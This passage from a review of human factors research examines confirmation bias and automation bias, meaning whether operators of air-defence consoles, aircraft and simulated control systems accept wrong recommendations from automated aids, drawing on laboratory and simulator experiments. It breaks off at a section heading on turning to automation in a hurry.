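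In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that Wason's students were using a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where one expects the rule to hold. This explanation is less damning than the one in many textbooks, which treat the students' results as proof that people avoid evidence against their beliefs. The strategy failed because Wason had chosen a rule so broad that it included every case the students' own rule allowed. Klayman and Ha also pointed out, as *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) notes, that positive testing may be the only way to find a decisive counterexample, for instance when a hypothesis is still vague.

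Positive tests are often sensible because, when the thing one is looking for is rare, the positive cases are usually the best place to look for errors. Suppose that ten of the 100 tracks on a display are hostile, and an operator's rule of thumb picks out ten tracks, of which six are hostile and four are friendly. The rule also misses four hostile tracks. Checking one of the ten tracks it picks out has a 40% chance of exposing a mistake, while checking one of the other 90 has a chance of about 4%. An operator who checks only tracks that the machine has labelled "hostile" is also using positive tests. This is an efficient way to find friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile, but it will never find a missile that the machine failed to flag.

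Positive testing does more harm when the operator is asking about a single track. Suppose 90% of attacking aircraft fly towards the ship, and 80% of airliners on a nearby route do so too. If the operator begins by thinking an attacker and an airliner are equally likely, learning that the aircraft is approaching should raise the chance of an attacker only from 50% to 53%. An operator who considers only the 90% will think the evidence is much stronger. Cheikes and colleagues describe a line of experiments, begun by Michael Doherty and others in 1979, in which people made this mistake. Given a choice of data about two hypotheses, they asked for more data about the one they favoured and did not check whether the other hypothesis would predict the same thing.

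On confirmation bias, Sharkey cites the best-known study of how people interpret evidence, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They recruited 48 students, half supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. Every student read about two supposed studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters swapped the results so that each method supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others. Students judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing, and then reported that their views had become stronger, although they had all read evidence on both sides.

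That last result is less secure than the rest because Lord and colleagues asked students how their attitudes had changed instead of measuring them before and after. When Arthur Miller and colleagues used both methods in 1993, people again said that their attitudes had become more extreme, but the direct measurements showed no such change.

Doubting a surprising result more than an expected one is also reasonable up to a point. Lord and colleagues accepted this, but faulted their students for then treating evidence they had already bent to fit a belief as fresh support for that belief. This double counting could seriously mislead an operator. The machine in the earlier example is right 97% of the time, so the odds that a "hostile" label is right are about 32 to 1. Suppose the aircraft then descends, which in this case is equally likely for an attacker and an airliner, so the odds should not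 change. An operator who reads the descent as an attack because of the label, and counts it as three times as likely for an attacker, now puts the odds at 97 to 1. Then a radio call comes in that is 50 times as likely if the aircraft is an airliner. The chance that the aircraft is hostile should now be 39%, but the operator puts it at 66%, having counted the label once on its own and again through the descent.

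Evidence on biased memory is more mixed. Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor (1979) had students read about a week in the life of a woman called Jane, who was sometimes outgoing and sometimes shy. Two days later, students asked to judge whether she would suit a job as an estate agent recalled more of her outgoing behaviour, while those asked about a job as a librarian recalled more of her shy behaviour. But in the same year, Reid Hastie and Purohit Kumar found that people who had formed an impression of someone remembered behaviour that clashed with it better than behaviour that fitted it. Because something that contradicts an expectation can stand out, an operator may well remember an odd reading. The danger is then mainly in how the operator explains it.

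### Inferred causes and intentions

Classic research on how people perceive causes is especially relevant to radar operators, who watch symbols move across a screen. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a square that moved until it touched a second square and stopped, at which point the second square moved off. Viewers reported that the first square had launched the second, although they knew these were only coloured shapes and nothing had been pushed. The impression disappeared if there was a delay of even about a fifth of a second before the second square moved. Michotte concluded in his 1946 book that people see causes directly instead of working them out, but later experiments with larger groups found that some viewers do not report the impression.

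People infer intentions almost as easily as causes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a box with a flap that opened and closed, then asked them to write down what happened. Only one student gave a mainly geometrical description. The others described living creatures, usually people, who fought, hid and chased each other.

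However, Heider and Simmel designed the film's movements to look like this, so seeing a fight in it was more like following a cartoon than making a mistake. Tao Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Brian Scholl (2010) came closer to showing a false inference in *The Wolfpack Effect*. They displayed arrowhead shapes that moved at random but always pointed at a disc, and people felt that the arrowheads were hunting it. The arrowheads also made people worse at steering the disc away from a real pursuer. Military displays often show a track's heading with a line or an arrow, so an aircraft that happens to point at the ship might look more purposeful than its behaviour warrants. But nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to shoot, and an aircraft, unlike a triangle, has a pilot whose intentions the operator has to infer correctly.

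People also infer causes when they read. Janice Keenan, Susan Baillet and Polly Brown (1984) timed students as they read a sentence about a boy covered in bruises. The students read it faster when the previous sentence said his brother had punched him than when it said the boy had gone to a neighbour's house to play, apparently because they then had to work out how one had led to the other. They later remembered pairs with a moderately clear connection best. Ran Hassin, John Bargh and James Uleman (2002) had people read that a woman spent a day among the sights and crowds of New York and then found her wallet missing. In a surprise memory test, "pickpocket" was a better reminder of the story than "sights", although only "sights" had appeared in it.

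These inferences may need little effort. Hasson and colleagues cite work by Alexander Todorov and James Uleman in which people inferred personality traits from short descriptions of behaviour, even when they were distracted or saw the descriptions very briefly. But Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff argued in 1992 that readers automatically infer only what they need to connect neighbouring sentences, or what comes to mind very easily, and do not routinely build larger stories. Sharkey's observer, who mistakes muckrakes for rifles, goes much further than a reader who thinks of a pickpocket, because the observer has to misidentify an object as well as explain an event. An expectation of hostile activity could plausibly cause both, but the reading experiments show only that people readily infer missing causes, usually sensible ones.

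Sharkey says that the literature on human supervisory control calls this habit "assimilation bias", citing a 1987 chapter by the computer scientists John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson. Their chapter is about a different problem, which is why office workers learned so little of what their software could do. One reason was that people interpret a new system in terms of what they already know, which Carroll and Rosson called assimilation. Someone who treats a word processor as a kind of typewriter gets started quickly, but may then misunderstand what the program is doing or never discover features that a typewriter lacks.

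The term fits Sharkey's example only loosely. Both involve old knowledge shaping how a person sees something new, but Carroll and Rosson's learners did not invent intentions or causal stories about other people. "Biased assimilation", the phrase in the title of the capital-punishment study, is closer to what happens when a belief in hostile activity leads someone to mistake a muckrake for a rifle. "Inferred cause" is a clearer name for what Sharkey describes. Carroll and Rosson's idea applies to a different problem at the console, where an operator who is used to one version of a classifier may assume that an updated version uses the same rules and misread its labels.

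### Missing evidence

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed that people easily overlook what a display leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to list the ways something can fail. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. People estimated how often each would be the cause.

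People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1%. The second group should have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems", which now included the missing branches, but they assigned only 14.0%. They gave most of the difference to the causes still on the tree, assigning 43.2% to the battery, compared with 26.4% in the first group. Experienced car mechanics made much the same mistake.

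People may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important, which would be sensible with most diagrams. This possibility weakens the conclusion that people cannot notice an omission. The effect is no less worrying for operators, who have just as much reason to trust the designer of a display. If a console lists "enemy aircraft", "missile" and "friendly fighter" as the possible identities, an operator may overestimate the probability of all three when the contact is really an airliner or a software fault.

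Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky (1996) used legal disputes to test how people respond to one-sided evidence. In one dispute, a union official visited a drugstore, the manager objected to where he was talking to employees, and the police led him away in handcuffs. The official then sued the store. Everyone read the basic facts, and some people also read the arguments of one side's lawyer, while others read those of both. Everyone then predicted how many jurors would find for the official. People who had read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side. They were also more confident than those who had read both, although their predictions were generally less accurate.

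People who had heard only one side knew this, and could have guessed much of what the other lawyer would say. Yet they were more confident when they had less information, although a rational reader would have become less sure. This result matches Kahneman's claim about missing evidence more directly than the other laboratory findings do. Asking people to rate the strength of the opposing case reduced the bias but did not remove it.

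The experiment still differs from the console in a way that could matter. In a legal case, the missing lawyer's arguments would certainly favour the other side. But when an operator notices that no flight plan is on the screen, the plan might not exist, might exist and identify an airliner, or might be a step away in another system. A missing plan is useful evidence only if the operator knows how often a friendly aircraft would have one on the screen. Its absence suggests an attacker if nearly all friendly aircraft do, but it is very weak evidence if the link to the civil database often fails. The operator cannot judge this if the display does not show whether the link is working.

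### Trained people

Students solving puzzles might behave differently from professionals who do similar work every day. In *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) gave US Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. According to Cheikes and colleagues, the analysts worked in pairs and first estimated which of three routes an enemy would attack along. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other and nine were neutral.

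The analysts' confidence was generally high from the beginning and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen, although evidence this evenly balanced should have left them about as unsure as before. They sought confirming reports and gave them more weight than contrary ones. They usually recognised that a contrary report counted against their choice, but they often treated it as neutral and sometimes decided that the enemy had planted it.

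Enemies do plant false reports, so the analysts had some reason to be suspicious. Suspicion becomes a bias when an analyst applies it only to unwelcome evidence, since a clever enemy would also plant reports that confirm what the analyst already thinks. The analysts rated the 45 reports only at the end, so it is unclear whether they discounted the contrary ones on arrival or did so later to justify a conclusion they had already reached.

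Cheikes and colleagues studied the same problem with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. They divided 100 points among three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. Early evidence favoured the first and third explanations, and later evidence counted against them. Half of the participants rated each piece of evidence as they read it.

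People gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they believed at the time, but their beliefs did not affect whether they saw an item as for or against an explanation. This is a milder fault than mistaking contrary evidence for support, and it may be easier to correct, since people who recognize contrary reports can at least count them. But the bias does not require haste, since the participants worked by email and had up to two hours.

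Studies of air-defence crews, who work faster than intelligence analysts, have found similar results. Leonard Adelman, Martin Tolcott and Terry Bresnick (1993) found that trained air-defence personnel gave more weight to later information when they revised their judgement after each item. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) then tested Patriot officers on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under some conditions, presenting the same information in a different order led the officers to identify an aircraft differently and take different action against it.

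In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about this research, Adelman explained when each order effect occurs. Officers keep their first impression if they can explain away the latest information; otherwise, they go with the latest information. Suppose an aircraft gives a friendly identification signal and then strays from its assigned corridor. An officer who already thinks it is friendly can assume the pilot is avoiding bad weather. If the aircraft strays first and then signals, the officer may suspect the signal is a trick.

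The order of evidence should make no difference if each item means the same thing wherever it comes. Sometimes the meaning does depend on order. For example, a crew learns more from an aircraft turning away after a warning than before one. The Patriot results therefore don't necessarily show errors, but they do show experienced officers building a story in which they interpret each new item in light of the earlier ones. A machine's label often comes early in that story. Under Adelman's rule, we would expect officers to keep the label despite later evidence that they can explain, such as a descent, and to abandon it when they get evidence that they can't explain, such as an airline pilot answering on the radio.

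Naval officers seem open to the same influence. In *Information Order and Outcome Framing* (2001), Bruce Perrin and colleagues had experienced officers assess unidentified aircraft in a simulated ship's combat centre. The officers leaned towards whatever the most recent information suggested. This does not fit well with the simple claim that people stick with the first cue, including one from a machine.

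Some mistakes in this work come from confusion or faulty memory rather than bias in weighing evidence. US Navy research on air defence, which grew after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, found that crews under time pressure and with ambiguous information carried an early threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of later information. They also mixed up track numbers, credited one aircraft with another's actions, and remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. An investigator might be unable to distinguish someone who misremembers a track's height from someone who has explained it away. Keeping a track's recent history on the screen should help with a memory failure, but a person determined to see an attack could still misread it.

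Displays can also influence how much bias appears. Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, found that trained naval intelligence analysts preferred evidence for the hypothesis they favoured, and that laying out the evidence graphically made their choices more balanced. Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, changed only the layout of a table. Among 161 people, those who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias than those who saw the reverse, the layout prescribed by a standard method for intelligence analysts. Because the amount of bias can vary with the display, the amount measured in an experiment cannot be assumed to apply at a console.

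### From the laboratory to the console

Most of these experiments cannot show how often an operator will make mistakes. The experimenters chose problems that people would get wrong, as Wason did with a rule that concealed every failure, and real tracks are not selected in this way. The students also had little relevant knowledge, made a single judgement about material that did not change, and faced no consequences for being wrong. An operator has training and sees a track change from second to second, so has more chances to notice an error but less time to think about any one reading.

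Almost none of the participants received advice from a machine, so they had no record of its past accuracy to weigh against the other evidence. For an operator, that record may be the best reason to accept a label. The Patriot experiments used realistic consoles, but they compared different orders of information and did not measure how much a label from software affects people's judgment. Measuring that would require giving one group a wrong recommendation from a machine, a second group the same recommendation from an equally accurate colleague, and a third group only the evidence.

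The studies also found these faults in different groups of people doing different tasks. Pantazi's students believed false statements, Brenner's were overconfident about one-sided evidence, and Tolcott's analysts discounted contrary reports, but nobody measured all three in the same person at the same time. Most of the studies did not use time pressure. Pantazi's listeners, Cheikes's analysts and the readers of one-sided legal cases all made their errors without being hurried, so these experiments cannot show that giving an operator less time causes the faults.

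## Simulator experiments with automated aids that fail

Simulator experiments include an automated aid, which most of the laboratory studies lacked. A person flies a simulated aircraft or runs a simulated plant with an aid that is usually right. At a few moments the experimenter chose in advance, the aid fails to report a real problem or gives a wrong instruction. The correct readings are on the screen, or a click away, the whole time.

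These readings are always available, so there is no dispute afterwards about whether participants had information that contradicted the aid. A comparison group doing the same task without the aid shows how many problems people would have missed anyway. Researchers have used similar designs for military tasks, such as redirecting missiles in flight to new targets.

### Students with a fallible monitor

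Skitka's gauge-watching experiment, published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, had such a comparison group. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes.

| Type of event | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 41% missed | 3% missed |
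| 6 wrong instructions from the aid | 65% followed | Received no instructions |

The students without the aid seem surprisingly good at the six unannounced events, given how many ordinary events they got wrong. Scoring probably explains part of this, because a student had to press the right button to get an ordinary event right, while Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it. She applied this lenient rule to both groups, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

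There is no comparison rate for wrong instructions, but the totals suggest one. Students without the aid averaged 83.68 correct responses out of 100, including 71.85 on the 88 ordinary events. That leaves 11.83 correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed for the other students, so those without it must have almost never pressed a button when the aid was wrongly telling the others to.

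Of the 39 students whose commission errors Skitka analysed, one resisted all six of the aid's wrong instructions and nine followed all six. Students who made more errors tended to believe that the aid improved their accuracy and that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges. But they reported these beliefs after the flights, so they may have been explaining what they had already done.

Students who had the aid steered no better than those who didn't, and found the task just as difficult. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the attention account, in which people move their attention from the automated task to their other work, because more attention to steering should have improved it. But students may have paid less attention to the gauges without paying more to steering.

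The flights could not show whether students overlooked the gauges or saw them and preferred the aid. Skitka therefore gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to shut down, given different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from +1 (always following the computer) to −1 (always following the gauges), they averaged 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

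Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios are good evidence against a general preference for computers, but weaker evidence against confirmation bias, because Skitka spelled out the contradiction and made sure every student understood it. A hurried operator has to notice the contradiction without help, and may interpret an ambiguous reading to fit the label.

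The scenarios also suggested that a preference for acting could explain some commission errors. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated the need for an emergency shutdown and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. Students leaned towards whichever source indicated the need for a shutdown, whether it was the computer (0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). In the flight simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges generally gave no reason to, so the same preference may have led some students to follow the aid.

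The same preference might not apply to a recommendation to fire, even though that is also a recommendation to act. Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, and students favoured it more strongly when doing nothing could release radiation. In the car scenario, they were more willing to pull over in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one. People seem to prefer acting when a mistaken action looks less dangerous than a mistaken failure to act. An operator who is unsure whether a track is an airliner or a missile may not know which mistake is less dangerous.

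### Airline pilots and cues that were never there

Pilots have more training than students and are used to checking instruments. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) had professional pilots, who normally flew aircraft with computer displays instead of dials, fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, a message falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although this went against their own stated rule for such messages.

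The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this link only when they went back over the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable makes people check. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

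When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had never appeared, an error researchers call phantom memory. For example, a pilot who had shut down a healthy engine might remember a high temperature reading that was never on the display.

Phantom memory resembles Kahneman's description of people building a coherent story out of whatever information they have. A real engine fire usually comes with other signs, so a pilot who believes in the fire knows which details would fit. But the study does not show when the pilots added them. They might have misread the display during the flight, or they might have read it correctly and added the details only when someone asked for an explanation. The false cue could have contributed to the decision only if they misread the display. Either way, an investigator needs a recording of the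 display, because even an operator's sincere account of it is unreliable.

Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argued that computer displays call for a different kind of thinking from the view through the window, which may explain why skilled pilots miss contradictions on their own instruments. An experienced pilot can look outside and recognise at once that it is time to descend. But a simple display can hide several modes and settings, and the pilot has to work out step by step whether they are consistent. If Mosier is right, the quick sense of doubt that experts rely on elsewhere will be less help in noticing a wrong label on a screen. This would not explain the errors of Skitka's students, who only had to glance at the gauge.

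### Constant reliability and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how monitoring changes over a session. They had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the system missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

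After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using one with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of system. Parasuraman and colleagues presented these results as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

The attention account explains both findings well, but an operator who monitored rationally might behave in much the same way. On the attention account, changes in a system's reliability regularly remind people that it needs watching, and people with no other tasks have nothing else to attend to. A rational operator would also check such a system more often, because old observations of it soon go out of date. Looking at the malfunction display mainly took time away from steering and fuel, so without those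 tasks the operator had little reason not to check. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to remove the other tasks and make each check as burdensome as before in some other way.

The participants could monitor a machine, at least in half-hour sessions, which is about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep effective watch. This makes it harder to argue that people simply cannot do so. An air-defence operator who also has to answer the radio and track several aircraft has a more difficult job.

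### Three routes to a commission error

An operator who follows a wrong recommendation may not have checked all the relevant evidence, may have looked at it without taking it in, or may have understood it and discounted it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tried to find out how often each happens.

The participants were engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an alarm came on and an automated aid diagnosed it. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each of these stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer recorded which evidence each student had opened. The researchers trained the students for hours, tested their knowledge of the faults and explicitly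 warned them to check every diagnosis.

In the first experiment, 42 students used an aid and 14 worked without one. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for those without it. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students accepted. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

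Eleven of the 18 had opened all the evidence they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had checked the readings without taking in what they saw. They thought confirmation bias unlikely, because the readings were unambiguous and the students were well trained.

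Viewing times are only indirect evidence, since a student could also explain away a reading very quickly. In the second experiment, with 88 new students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They asked which readings the student had checked and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis.

| Route to the error | Students | Account that predicts it |
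|---|---|---|
| Did not check all the necessary evidence | 6 | All three accounts |
| Opened all the evidence but could not report it correctly | 4 | Attention |
| Could report the contrary evidence but followed the aid | 1 | Automatic reasoning |

All three accounts predict incomplete checking. But a rational operator would have no reason to open a reading and then ignore it, because that takes most of the effort of a check without the benefit. They could reasonably overrule weak contrary evidence, but the readings in this experiment were decisive.

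These results count against the view that operators usually see the contradiction and explain it away. But inattention and confirmation bias are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Three of the four students who could not report the evidence said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may have barely looked and then guessed, or seen what they expected to see. Their answers resemble the pilots' phantom memories, even though they were questioned immediately after the decision.

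The sample is also very small. With one case in 11, the true share of commission errors that come from knowingly discounting evidence could plausibly be as high as 40%. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked, so poor recall seems to be associated with accepting the wrong diagnosis.

Many students checked everything and still got it wrong, so a supervisor's log that an operator opened the radar history and the flight plan before approving a launch does not show that the operator understood them. It is still better evidence of verification than a log of the approval alone. Requiring operators to open the evidence would have prevented at most six of the 11 errors in the second experiment.

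The students' checking habits partly support the rational account. In the first experiment, they looked at fewer and fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, but kept checking about 93% of those they needed to verify the diagnosis. This is an efficient way to save effort. They were less thorough when a check was harder, especially if they had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The students with the most automated aid skipped more of these difficult checks than the others.

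The second experiment also tested whether people become careless after an aid has worked well for a long time. Five of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after the aid had been right 20 times in a row, and six of 44 did so after it had been right only five times. These results show no sign of the learned carelessness that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, but the sessions lasted at most a couple of hours, and carelessness might take months to develop.

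An earlier failure made much more difference. Of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail at the start of the session, two accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust, which then recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not fall correspondingly as their trust recovered. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

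The results of such an experiment therefore depend on when the failure occurs. If each person meets only one failure, the experimenter learns how people respond to a complete surprise but cannot tell a habitually careless person from one who had a momentary lapse. Using several failures per person, as Skitka did, means that the later ones are no longer surprises. Her aid failed on 12 of 100 events, far more often than most people would tolerate in a working system, and students still followed most of its wrong instructions.

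The stakes were also low. Manzey's students received €70 for completing the study, and a wrong repair endangered nobody. Under the rule for rational checking, they might therefore skip checks that they would make if lives were at risk. But they also faced no threat, such as an incoming missile, that would make slow checking dangerous. If mistakes and delays both did more harm, the error rate could rise or fall.

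### The dispute over degree of automation

Manzey's first experiment also compared three aids. One only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the actions needed to deal with it, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. About the same number of students accepted the wrong diagnosis with each aid (six, seven and five out of 14). But when the researchers took the aids away, students who had used the most automated one were no better at stabilising the system by hand than they had been at the start, while the others had improved with practice.

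Many researchers expect a wider trade-off of this kind, in which automating more of a task helps people perform better while the automation works but makes them perform worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), compare this to taller trees falling harder when they are cut down. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014 by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and another colleague.

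The meta-analysis ranked the aids in each experiment by how much they did and correlated the ranks with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. People also tended to understand the situation less well with more automation (−0.29). Performance after a failure seemed to worsen most between aids that analyse information and aids that select actions (−0.90), but that figure comes from only two experiments, one of them Manzey's.

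Taking over from a broken aid is also a different problem from noticing that a working aid is wrong. An operator whose aid goes blank knows it has failed and has to remember how to do the job, while one who sees a false "hostile" label may have the necessary skill but not realize it is needed. Manzey's results suggest that more automation can harm manual skill without making people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

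Manzey and colleagues describe another experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the information. Their performance fell further with the aid that made recommendations.

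Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the general trade-off applies to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of degree of automation on any of the measures in the meta-analysis. The icing experiment was the only one of the four in which performance improved with more automation when the aid worked.

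Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the idea in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it did not reduce their workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

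Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working correctly, so it is unsurprising that more help did no harm. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which recorded whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew their current values. Each ordering of the conditions had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect an effect. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process when the automation did more.

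The objection about the valve is decisive for automation bias, because the aid was correct and the plant was broken. The crews received no wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show whether licensed operators would have followed it. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that the evidence for a general trade-off comes mostly from students with a few hours of training. Professionals may know their plant well enough to notice when an aid makes no sense, or they may have seen the aid work for so many years that they no longer check it.

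Testing this would require giving licensed crews an aid that sometimes gives wrong recommendations, but too rarely for them to expect it. If the aid failed once in 1,000 recommendations, a crew that handled 50 an hour would need an average of 20 hours in the simulator to encounter one failure. Researchers can make failures more common to save time, but the crews would then have good reason to watch the aid more closely than they do at work.

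## Experiments that vary the time available and the operator's power to decide

Sharkey expects operators to accept more of a machine's mistakes when they have less time to think. The simulator experiments could not test this because the experimenters did not vary the time available. Other researchers have varied the time, or the operator's power to stop the machine, and their results conflict, partly because a person may be able to choose an answer in five seconds but need ten to check the machine's.

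### Redirecting missiles

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight when a new target appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send. They gave 64 engineering students a paper table of missiles and targets and asked them to circle the best missile for the new target, while classmates timed them with stopwatches.

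Each student did this once with a plain table and once with a table that ranked the candidate missiles using circles shaded from white (poor fit) to black (best fit). Half of the students also had intelligence that the computer's ranking did not include, and that intelligence made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

Students decided much faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Those given a wrong ranking decided as quickly as those given a correct one and made more mistakes (p = 0.024). In Manzey's life-support experiment, the students who caught the aid's error had slowed down to study the contradictory readings, so the equal times here may mean that many students never tried to resolve the conflict.

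This is fairly weak evidence of automation bias. Students with a wrong ranking had an extra piece of information to consider, which may have made their problem harder with or without the computer. Cummings and Guerlain do not report how well students did on that same problem unaided. They also compared different students using a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same person, and they acknowledge that the test does not establish cause and effect. As a precaution, they removed the computer's recommendations from their next prototype but let it find the available missiles.

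The students all worked under the same conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure makes the problem worse. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) nevertheless cites her 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids for the view that automation bias is "particularly problematic" under time pressure.

### Vetoing an attack

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, studied what happens when the computer can fire unless somebody stops it. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated unmanned aircraft that were attacking a list of targets. Three people worked with each of these kinds of automation:

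| Automation | What the computer did | Who ordered each shot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a text table | The operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | Also warned of busy periods and recommended postponing particular targets | The operator |
| Super active | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired by itself | The computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

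The super-active version was management by exception, with up to 30 seconds' notice before each action. Everyone completed a calm half-hour session with seven unexpected changes and a busy one with 13. Sometimes a message cancelled a target, and the operator had to make sure no aircraft fired on it.

Aircraft fired on cancelled targets eight times, seven of them in the busy sessions. Cummings and Mitchell suggest in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that operators with a veto were complacent and let the computer fire without checking the latest orders. But the differences between the four kinds of automation were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). Operators with the text table also did badly, even though they ordered every shot themselves. They probably forgot or missed the cancellations, and the same lapse could explain why other operators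 failed to use their veto.

The effect of busy sessions is better supported (p = 0.034). If every planned opportunity for this mistake had arisen, operators would have made it on about 19% of opportunities in busy sessions and 4% in calm ones. The veto period was no shorter in the busy sessions, but operators had more to do during it. This fits the attention account better than the idea that 30 seconds is too short to reason about a shot.

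Advice can also use up time. Operators whose computer recommended postponing targets performed worst in the busy sessions, because they kept trying to rearrange the schedule while aircraft needed immediate attention. They had to request each postponement, and the chance of approval fell from 86% for a request made 15 minutes ahead to about 12% for one made a minute ahead. Operators knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but often kept asking until the last moment.

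No participant in the experiment had a computer that prepared a shot and waited for approval, so it did not compare management by exception with management by consent. Cummings and Mitchell describe two experiments by Ruff and colleagues that made this comparison, with people supervising up to four unmanned aircraft. In the first, people performed best and had the best awareness under management by consent, but the second found no difference. So there is little evidence that operators check less carefully when they can only veto the computer's action.

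### Turning to automation in a hurry

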